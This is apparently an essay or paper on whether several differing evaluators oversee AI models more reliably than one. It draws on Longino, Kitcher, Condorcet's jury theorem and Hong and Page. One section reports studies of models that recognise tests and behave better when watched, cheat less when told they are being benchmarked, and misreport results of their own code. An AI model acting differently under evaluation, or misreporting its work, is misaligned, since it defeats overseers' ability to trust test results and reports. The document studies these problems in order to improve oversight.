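Developers neglect a different set of harms in the reports they publish with new models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 of these reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The average was 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. The comparison favors outsiders because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for studies of these subjects. More worryingly, developers have mostly stopped reporting environmental costs, though they evidently knew how to. The average score for this subject fell from 2.0 for models released in the second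 quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another said companies report nothing about the environment because it has become a touchy subject. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders can do little to fill that gap without information from the company. Outsiders are also biased in which models they study, focusing mostly on popular American ones, followed by Chinese ones.

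Kitcher's deliberators might well decide that carbon emissions matter less than biological weapons, but they would compare the two first. These interviews suggest that companies instead drop a subject because it is embarrassing or unprofitable.

### OpenAI asks a thousand people

Some developers have consulted the public about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on matters where people's values differ, and ranked four possible answers to each. Participants also explained their rankings, rated ready-made criteria for a good answer, and could add criteria of their own.

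To compare participants' views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views, because the AI model had already learned from data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

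Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some for the next version, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. The survey influenced the Spec, but OpenAI made the final decisions and did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, also used the participants' criteria to test OpenAI's models. They kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests and scored the models' answers against them. To check the scores, they asked 982 people, most of them from the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better,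 getting about 75 per cent of comparisons right.

Combining people's views can hide their disagreements. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list of criteria included both leaving out religious commentary unless the user wanted it and explaining the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues shortened the list for each request to at most four popular criteria that were compatible with one another, and the short list for this request includes neither of these. A model's score on the short list therefore doesn't depend on how it handles a point that participants disagreed about.

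The survey falls well short of Kitcher's procedure. Participants worked alone, so they couldn't hear one another's reasons and revise their views, and OpenAI acknowledges that larger changes would need more deliberation and expert advice. More importantly, OpenAI chose the requests, so the public helped decide what counts as a good answer but not what to ask. Anyone more concerned about a model's carbon emissions than about how it answers had no way to say so.

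### Good questions and correct answers

If a representative body had chosen the requests, OpenAI's exercise would have been more legitimate, because people who have to live with these models would have had a say in what the company examines. But the measurements would have been no more accurate, since a vote doesn't change whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A panel that picks the right question may still get a wrong answer from a bad test. Kitcher's account is about which questions to ask and who is entitled to choose them, so it bears only indirectly on whether the answers are correct.

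"This model is safe" is a broader claim than "this model passed its tests". Anyone who infers the first from the second assumes that the tests cover every harm that matters. If Harding is right, the people who suffer a neglected harm are well placed to notice that the tests miss it.

The public also has a claim to help set the standard a result must meet. Kitcher's 2011 book extends the ideal of well-ordered science to the decision to accept a result as public knowledge. That decision requires judging whether the result is true enough for its purpose, and the argument from inductive risk applies to that judgment. A representative panel could reasonably decide that a test for dangerous behaviour is acceptable if it misses no more than one case in a hundred, but it would need evaluators to measure how many cases the test actually misses.

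## From objectivity to reliability: the argument applied to AI oversight

The evaluators who measure how many dangerous cases a test misses have to get the answer right. The argument for giving that job to several differing evaluators has six steps:

1. Verdicts on AI systems rest on background assumptions.
2. A single evaluator cannot see all of its own assumptions.
3. Critics who differ from one another expose more of them.
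4. Their criticism changes verdicts.
5. Those changes tend toward the truth.
6. AI oversight can provide the conditions that such criticism needs.

If all six are true, plural oversight should be more reliable than a single evaluator. The first four follow Longino closely. The fifth infers reliability from objectivity, which is a bigger step than it looks, and the sixth depends on facts about AI models and the companies that make them.

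### Models that recognise tests

Like the thousand refusals, any good behaviour in a test is consistent with both a harmless model and one that detected the test. An evaluator who calls the model safe is assuming that it didn't detect the test, or that detecting it didn't change its behaviour. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

Models are quite good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from a collection of 746, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The newest models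 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

A model might recognise a test only when someone asks about it, so Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to partly distinguish tests from real use. But what a model represented internally didn't always match what it wrote, so evaluators can't rely on its written output to show whether it has recognised a test. In the experiments reported in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), leading models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test.

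There is also evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios that offered a tempting chance to do so. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports the same pattern from work at Apollo Research, where removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

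*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cruder experiment, which added one sentence to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

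Anthropic has looked for the effect too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company audited Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers don't know how much to discount a good result.

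The right discount could be large. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that a dangerous model misbehaves in a test unless it detects that it is being tested, while a safe model always behaves. If dangerous models never detect the test, a clean result proves that a model is safe. If they detect it half the time, a model with a clean result still has about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they detect it nine times in ten, the chance is about 9 per cent, hardly lower than the 10 per cent before the test.

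Other verdicts depend on assumptions in more ordinary ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, yet none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Whether that is alarming depends on which number one thinks matters. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of the next biology threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it. He rejects the company's similar decision about an autonomy threshold, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

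### Finding assumptions and changing verdicts

In research on evaluation awareness, outsiders have noticed other people's assumptions. An earlier team used one fixed set of questions for every model and drew its real conversations from a mixture of models. Li and colleagues found that the fixed questions worked badly on some models, and that the identity of the model in the real conversations accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. This was enough to reorder the rankings, since every model they tested rated Claude's conversations as more like real use. They corrected for both problems. But they used the same basic method as the earlier team, so this is better evidence for having a second evaluator than for having a very different one.

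People sometimes catch their own mistakes, too. Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat, and its accounts of its work sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders were wrongly accusing it. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. But peralice came to doubt and change the post's original title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", only because of a reader's comment.

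Insiders and outsiders probably notice different things. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but argues that outsiders can build expertise in detecting scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, by studying several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum also credits insiders with deeper knowledge and outsiders with independent methods and fresh perspectives. Both have an interest in the matter, since Apollo's business is evaluating models and the Forum is made up of AI companies, but the division they describe is plausible.

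The best example of very different critics comes from medicine. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) recall in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that AIDS activists in the 1980s objected to drug trials whose participants were too much alike. Researchers responded by developing a second valid kind of trial, closer to ordinary clinical practice, alongside the conventional one. The activists changed how researchers worked, probably for the better.

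### Does criticism lead toward the truth?

Criticism can also lead an evaluator to reverse a correct verdict. Suppose an evaluator passes a hundred models, of which ninety are safe and ten are dangerous, so ninety verdicts are correct. Critics then persuade the evaluator to reverse five of the ten wrong verdicts. If the critics also cause one in ten of the correct verdicts to be reversed, nine become wrong, and the number of correct verdicts falls to 86. If they cause only one in thirty to be reversed, three become wrong, and the number rises to 92.

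Let r be the share of verdicts that are right before criticism, a the chance that criticism reverses a wrong verdict, and b the chance that it reverses a right one. Criticism improves reliability when a/b is greater than r/(1 − r). An evaluator who is right 90 per cent of the time needs critics who are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. The better the evaluator, the harder it is for critics to help. Longino's condition of uptake doesn't distinguish between reversing a wrong verdict and reversing a right one.

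Freedman (2009) emphasizes this gap in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*. She grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot an unwarranted assumption. But a claim that survives everyone's criticism has only met the community's own standards, and communities have often agreed on false theories. Diversity could keep a community from falsehood only if it guaranteed that those standards were sound. Freedman concludes that the real value of diversity is political, because it makes research answer to a wider range of human needs. She would decide which kinds of diversity matter by asking who benefits from science and who bears its burdens. That is a good way to choose Kitcher's representative deliberators, but it gives a company no reason to hire someone who inspects a model's internal workings as well as someone who holds test conversations.

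For example, five organisations with very different staff might all agree to pass any model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. They could argue over individual transcripts for months without asking whether the model would also refuse dangerous requests from real criminals.

Longino had argued in *The Fate of Knowledge*, seven years before Freedman's paper, that the world limits which standards can work for a community. She prefers the term "conformation", or fit, which comes in degrees and covers models and diagrams as well as sentences. A map has to fit the ground only in the respects that matter for its purpose. People choose the purpose, but the ground determines whether the map fits. A community with bad standards will sooner or later find that its results don't fit. As Longino puts it, "Hunger pangs are not banished on the say-so of tea leaves". Freedman replies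 that Longino assumes this realism without arguing for it, and that we need some reason to think the world will reliably correct us.

Freedman is right that nothing in Longino's four conditions guarantees this, but a company does not need a guarantee. If diverse critics notice more assumptions, and someone can test those assumptions, diversity should improve the odds of a correct verdict. That is an epistemic benefit even if it sometimes fails. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether critics can run experiments. For example, if they suspect that a model behaves well because it recognises tests, they can get some evidence by adding or removing signs of a test. Freedman's objection is much more serious if critics can only argue.

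### Wray's defence and the outside standard

Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, had already answered three critics. Kitcher accused Longino of relativism, saying she reduced truth to what people accept. He holds that knowledge must be true, and that social conditions matter because some make individuals' beliefs better grounded. Wray replies that Longino denies that knowledge requires truth, but doesn't redefine truth. On this view, a wire-and-plastic model of DNA, which is neither true nor false, counts as knowledge because it has survived criticism from various perspectives and helps people carry out practical projects.

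This is a fair defence of Longino, because a practical project can fail no matter how many people agree with it. It is less helpful for a release decision, because the company needs a specific sentence to be true, such as "This model will not help anyone build a nerve agent."

Frederick Schmitt charged Longino with incoherence because, in his view, she holds that interests inevitably affect which theories scientists choose, yet wants to reduce their effects. Wray answers that Longino objects only to merely subjective preferences and wants to encourage social arrangements that make criticism possible. To show that some arrangements are better than others, Wray cites the sociologist Joseph Ben-David, whose work suggests that scientists in decentralised academic systems respond more readily to criticism and new ideas than those in centralised ones. This is closer to the evidence the argument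 needs because it compares whole arrangements, but scientists who respond more readily to criticism are not necessarily right more often.

The philosopher Louise Antony raised a related worry that discussion can strengthen people's biases instead of correcting them. Wray replies that Longino endorses only interaction that meets her conditions. That makes Longino's position consistent, but it doesn't show how often discussions that meet the conditions still go wrong.

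Solomon, who wants communities to spread their biases evenly, thinks Longino is too individualistic, because in Longino's account criticism works by helping individual scientists reason better. Solomon instead calls a community rational to the extent that it chooses the theories with the most empirical success, even if none of its members reasons well. Wray objects that nobody can follow this standard, since people only learn afterwards which theory succeeds. A scientist can, however, ask today whether they have responded to criticism.

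Kitcher judges a community by whether it reaches the truth, and Solomon judges it by its empirical success. Both standards lie outside the community's own procedures, and so does reliability. Reliability is the right standard for AI oversight because people harmed by a model are not helped by its evaluators having argued properly. But Wray's objection applies to reliability too, because when a company releases a model, it can check whether its evaluators answered their critics but not whether their verdict is right.

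A company could connect objectivity to reliability by building a track record. It could train some models to have hidden faults, then give them to a single evaluator and to a group of differing critics with the same total budget. It would count the faults each finds and the false alarms each raises. If groups that meet Longino's conditions usually do better, the company would have good reason to trust such a group's verdict on a new model, at least for faults like the ones it planted.

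### Longino's ideas in AI training

González Barman and colleagues think partisan raters can together produce balanced output, and they apply Longino's ideas to the whole process of training a model on human feedback. Choosing more varied raters isn't enough, because all of them may follow the same instructions about what to prioritize. For example, OpenAI first told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed that priority for the final evaluations.

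They therefore want a diverse panel to write the instructions and monitor how raters apply them. The panel would start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when deciding which values to exclude. Developers would try to preserve disagreements instead of averaging them, and raters who disagreed could discuss their ratings and revise them. This discussion is the suggestion closest to Longino's view, because raters would have to answer one another and not just vote.

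Nobody has yet shown that the proposal produces more accurate models. González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a broader group of raters may know less about a specialised subject, and suggest giving more weight to those with relevant expertise. Many ratings concern values, such as how a chatbot should discuss a political dispute. More perspectives can make these ratings fairer to the people affected, but not more reliable where there is no fact to get right.

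Kou and colleagues don't draw on Longino, but they describe a field that doesn't meet her conditions. Machine-learning papers often promise social benefits without offering evidence. Kou and colleagues define accountability as answering to a forum that can question people, pass judgment and impose consequences, and no such forum connects machine-learning researchers with the people their work affects. The field rewards high scores on shared benchmarks, and journals and conferences may dismiss other work as irrelevant. Kou and colleagues suggest that researchers should defend claims about social benefits with evidence, as they already do for claims about performance. They criticize research papers, not safety evaluations, but many evaluators come from the same field and may bring its habits with them.

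### How AI oversight differs from science

Unlike the moon rocks that the Apollo scientists argued about, an AI model may behave differently because someone is examining it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators have to allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically. This problem affects a single evaluator at least as much as a group. In the example where a dangerous model recognises half of all tests, one clean result leaves a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Clean results from five evaluators would reduce this to about 0.3 per cent if the model had to recognise each evaluator's tests separately. If it could recognise all five evaluators' tests from the same clue, the chance would still be 5 per cent. The problem is therefore a reason to use a group of evaluators,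 but only if their methods really differ.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, just as developers want to protect their models. But other people can't easily criticise a test they haven't seen. This is a particular problem for plural oversight, which depends on evaluators checking one another's work.

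The company also controls the evidence. Scientists often withhold data too, but a rival can usually collect more on the same question, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5.2 to check the company's account of its training. The think tank IAPS judges in *Evaluation Awareness* that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Apollo Research (2026) wants outsiders to have deeper access because a model's good behaviour in a test is less informative when the model can tell it is being tested.

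This weakens the case for outside evaluators, whether one or several. A single evaluator inside the company would have the evidence, but would also share the company's interest in launching. A company will find it easier to trust one outside organisation with its secrets than five. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. That is better than having no outsider look, but everyone else then has to trust the conclusion, so that party becomes the single evaluator on the questions where the secrets matter most.

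Release decisions can't wait for the slow correction that Longino describes. The debate over man the hunter has lasted for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated Fable 5, which was already in general use, as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own aims and conduct. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as low rather than very low, because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The correction was fairly quick by scientific standards, but people were already using the model. Findings about models can go out of date even faster. Four days after peralice reported that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test, Fable 5.2 became an exception.

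Lack of time mostly hurts plural oversight, because criticism and replies take longer than one person's verdict. But a fast verdict isn't more likely to be right, and part of the delay is avoidable. A company can set a deadline for criticism, decide based on what it has received by then, and require its evaluators to deal with the remaining objections before the next release. Successive models often have similar faults, so criticism that arrives too late for one model can still improve the verdict on the next.

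Some mistakes can't be corrected. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and nobody can undo an attack that a model has already helped someone carry out. Mill and Popper expected people to learn from their errors, but learning doesn't help if the first error is catastrophic. A group of evaluators has this problem as much as a single evaluator does, because neither gets a second attempt.

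It does change how much accuracy is worth giving up for caution. In the example of the hundred models, critics who overturned nine correct verdicts reduced the total correct from 90 to 86, but they also cut the number of dangerous models released from ten to five. That is a good trade if releasing a dangerous model is more than about twice as bad as holding back a safe one. A single evaluator could also become more cautious by raising the pass mark. But if the dangerous models behave perfectly because they recognise the test, a higher pass mark will hold back only safe ones.

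## When combining several verdicts reduces error

A company with several verdicts on the same model needs a rule for combining them into one decision. The simplest is a majority vote. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its individual members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains in its modern form, applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct, such as "safe" and "unsafe". It has two assumptions:

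- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is more than one half.
- **Independence:** knowing whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1 as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

Suppose three independent judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five judges, this rises to 94.2 per cent. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, less often than a single judge.

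A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. If someone who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two independent colleagues who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 86.8 per cent of the time. The majority is more accurate than the expert alone only if each colleague is right more than 75 per cent of the time. The company could give the expert's vote more weight, but only if it knows who the expert is.

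Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Evaluators who haven't conferred may still make the same errors because they have read the same papers, learned the same methods or seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence is misleading for one model in ten, perhaps because those models recognise tests. If each evaluator is right seven times in eight when the evidence is good and one time in eight when it is misleading, each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall.

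| Number of evaluators | Majority right, if errors are independent | Majority right, if one model in ten misleads everyone | Majority right on the misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.7% | 1.6% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% | Nearly 0% |

Extra evaluators still help overall, but they can't raise the group's reliability above 90 per cent, and they make it more likely to be wrong about the models that mislead people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result, in which a very large group is correct roughly as often as its shared evidence points to the correct answer. It rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

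### The effective number of judges

Evaluators often give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and the company can average them. Suppose n evaluators estimate how dangerous a model is. Their errors are zero on average, each has variance s² (the average squared error), and any two have correlation r. The variance of the average's error follows in three steps:

1. The average's error is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n².
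2. The variance of the sum consists of n individual variances of s² each, plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each.
3. Dividing by n² gives s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, which is the same as s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding evaluators reduces only the second term in the brackets. If each evaluator is typically wrong by 10 points and r is 0.25, the average of five is typically wrong by 6.3 points, compared with 4.5 if their errors were independent. With r at 0.25, no number of evaluators would bring the typical error of the average below 5 points.

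The average of m independent evaluators has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This is the effective number of evaluators, meaning how many independent ones would do as well as these n. When r is positive, m never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation | Effective number, 5 judges | Effective number, 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | None |
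| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Two independent evaluators are therefore at least as good as any number of equally able ones whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between the errors of real AI judges has to be measured.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that analyzing judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Three judges could score a model's safety at 70, 71 and 72 whether the correct score is 71 or 50. Their disagreement shows only the part of their errors that differs, which averaging already reduces. Finding the shared part requires an outside check, such as testing the judges on models with planted faults. The check must also be accurate, because random mistakes in it look exactly like an error that all the judges share.

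Shared errors do more damage when a company uses the scores to choose between models. If it trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best average score, it will tend to pick one that the evaluators overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that, when errors follow a bell curve, the chosen version is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average score's error and K is the number of versions. For the five evaluators above, this limit is about 15 points if r is 0.25 and 11 if their errors are independent.

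### Five evaluators with the same blind spot

Averages matter less when evaluators are looking for a hidden fault, because only one of them needs to find it. If five evaluators each miss a fault 40 per cent of the time and their misses are independent, all five will miss it about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵).

Suppose they all use the same method, and 20 per cent of faults are invisible to it. Each evaluator misses 25 per cent of the rest, so each still misses 40 per cent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). But all five miss a fault about 20 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵). Adding more evaluators who use this method would hardly lower that rate, because nearly all the faults that all five miss are invisible to it.

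| Who looks for the fault | Chance that everyone misses it |
|---|---|
| Five evaluators with the same blind spot | 20% |
| Two evaluators whose methods fail independently | 16% |
| One evaluator who misses 15% | 15% |
| Four evaluators with the same blind spot, and one whose method fails independently of theirs | 8% |
| Five independent evaluators | 1% |

Two evaluators who differ do better than five who are alike, although all seven are equally good individually. One evaluator who is able enough does better than either group, so diversity doesn't make up for a difference in ability this large. But a company that already has the five similar evaluators can cut its chance of missing a fault from 20 to 8 per cent without finding anyone that good, by replacing one of the five with someone no better who uses a different method.

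The effective number of judges doesn't reliably predict how often all of them will miss a fault. The misses of the five similar evaluators have a correlation of 0.375, which makes their effective number exactly two, yet all five miss a fault more often than two independent evaluators would. Suppose instead that 36 per cent of faults are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each evaluator independently misses 62.5 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 40 per cent overall, and the correlation is still 0.375, but all five now miss a fault only 6 per cent of the time. Correlations between pairs therefore don't determine how often all the evaluators will fail together, and a company that wants to know this has to measure it directly.

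### Who can block a release

In the calculation so far, one evaluator's alarm is enough to stop a release. Under that rule, false alarms can block many safe systems. If five independent evaluators each raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe systems, together they will block 41 per cent of all safe systems (1 − 0.9⁵).

It could require more than one alarm. The table assumes that false alarms are independent in both groups, even when the evaluators share a blind spot.

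| Alarms needed to block | Safe systems blocked | Unsafe systems released, independent evaluators | Unsafe systems released, same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 1% | 20% |
| Two of five | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Three of five | 1% | 32% | 28% |

A single evaluator would block 10 per cent of safe systems and release 40 per cent of unsafe ones. Requiring two alarms out of five is better on both counts, even with the blind spot. A majority vote loses most of the advantage of independence, because it releases nearly a third of unsafe systems even though at least one evaluator has noticed the fault in almost all of them. Evaluators who share a blind spot do slightly better under this rule than independent ones, because they tend to notice the same faults and so form a majority more often.

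The best rule depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much harm they do. Suppose five independent evaluators review a hundred models, ten of which are dangerous. Letting one alarm block a release, instead of requiring two, would prevent about 0.8 dangerous releases and hold back about 30 more safe models. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 38 times as bad as holding back a safe one, which it easily could be if the dangerous model might help someone cause a pandemic.

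### Can diversity beat ability?

In these examples, a sufficiently able evaluator beats a diverse pair. Lu Hong and Scott Page's well-known paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) seems to show the opposite. It reports that a team chosen at random from a diverse population of intelligent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals.

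Their theorem is about searching for the best of several possible solutions. A problem solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and either keeps it or replaces it with another. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists its assumptions, which amount to these:

- Everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, and there are no ties.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
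- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, and one solver has the highest average result.
- Whenever a solution is not the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- A group works in turn, each member starting from the last one's result, until nobody can improve it.
- There are unlimited copies of each solver, and extra copies of the same solver achieve nothing more.

Given these assumptions, at some group sizes a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a large pool.

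Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best solver turns a into b and c into d, but gets stuck at b, and averages 0.75. A second solver can only turn b into c, and averages 0.69. Working together they always reach d, because the second solver moves the first from b to c, while a hundred copies of the best solver would still get stuck at b.

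In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson points out that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties, and argues that the corrected version is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, and you choose a group of fifty by throwing a die fifty times. You will almost certainly get at least one copy of each solver, and by assumption all six together always succeed. If you instead choose the best fifty from 10,000 throws, you will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The "diverse" group wins because it contains every solver, including the best one. This model also doesn't resemble hiring, because employers don't choose fifty people from six applicants, and fifty people can divide up the work, unlike fifty copies of an algorithm.

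Romaniega agrees that the conclusion is built into the assumptions, but overstates the case by claiming that no group in the four-solution example can outperform the best solver without including it. The third solver can only turn a into b, but together with the second it averages 0.81, better than the best solver's 0.75.

Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that most of Thompson's criticisms are mistaken or irrelevant, and that Thompson doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. A theorem can be trivial and still draw attention to something people overlook. But Page had compared the certainty of the claim that diversity trumps ability to that of 1 + 1 = 2, and had applied it to choosing two hundred employees from thousands of candidates, a use the theorem doesn't support.

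#### The simulation

Hong and Page's stronger evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. It checked the points those distances ahead, moved if the new point was higher, and stopped when none of its steps helped. A group of nine randomly chosen solvers, working in turn, reached an average height of 94.8, while a group of the nine best individual solvers reached 92.5. The random group did better on 97.6 per cent of the 1,000 circles. The best solvers did worse as a group because they were too similar. On one circle, for example, all nine used steps of 4 and 12.

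Thompson argued that the random groups won because of randomness, not diversity, since groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random ones. But that comparison used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which treats the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same step sizes. Grim and colleagues instead chose groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. This result answers Thompson well, and it suggests that a company should look at which methods its evaluators cover between them, since two evaluators may describe the same tests in different words.

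Grim and colleagues also found that random groups do not always beat the best solvers. When heights are random, a solver that does well on one circle is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. To model expertise, the researchers made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over from one circle to another. Once the circles were smooth enough, the best solvers won, though only narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Random groups won again when the range of possible step sizes was wider.

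An evaluator who is good at finding faults in one AI model is probably good at finding them in the next, which favours choosing the best evaluators. But there are many ways to test a model, which favours choosing evaluators who differ from each other. A company can't learn from the simulation which of these matters more. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated Hong and Page's work, concludes that the models don't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

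#### Diversity and ability in a vote

In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) asks the same question about voting. Each voter copies an outside opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. A group is more diverse if its members copy the leader less often, and more competent if they favour the correct option by a larger margin, Δp. Reducing one group's copying by ε helps at least as much as raising the other group's margin by λ when ε is at least λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp).

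For example, suppose both groups start with a margin of 50 percentage points and copy the leader 20 per cent of the time. Reducing the copying by a little over 5 points then helps as much as increasing the margin by 10. For AI evaluators, the "leader" might be a popular benchmark or the developer's own account of its model. This example may overstate the value of independence, because Karge compares the lowest success rates that the model guarantees, which allow for a leader who misleads everyone. If the leader is usually right, copying may do little harm or even help.

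### What a vote leaves out

Political theorists use Condorcet's theorem to model counting votes and Hong and Page's to model deliberation, as Landemore and Sakai note in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*. Condorcet's voters report only their verdicts, while Hong and Page's solvers pass on what they have found so that the next one can start from there. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, calls this "baton-passing" and argues that it is worth keeping even though Hong and Page's theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases. For example, one evaluator might notice that a model's answers change when a request mentions a date, without knowing why. Another could use that clue to find a hidden trigger that neither would have found if they had only voted.

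Discussion also lets people check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose the five independent evaluators share their findings and block a release if any finding still stands after the others have tried to explain it away. If they dismiss nine out of ten false alarms and no real ones, they will block about 5 per cent of safe systems instead of 41, and still release only 1 per cent of unsafe ones. Even if they also wrongly dismiss one real finding in ten, they will release only about 2 per cent of unsafe systems, and no voting rule in the table comes close to these error rates.

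These figures depend on evaluators recognising a real fault when a colleague shows it to them, as Hong and Page's solvers always recognise a better solution. That is reasonable for a transcript in which the model explains how to make a nerve agent, but much less so for a suspicion that the model behaves well only because it knows it is in a test. There may be no evidence that would settle the suspicion, and the other evaluators may persuade the only one who is right to change their verdict.

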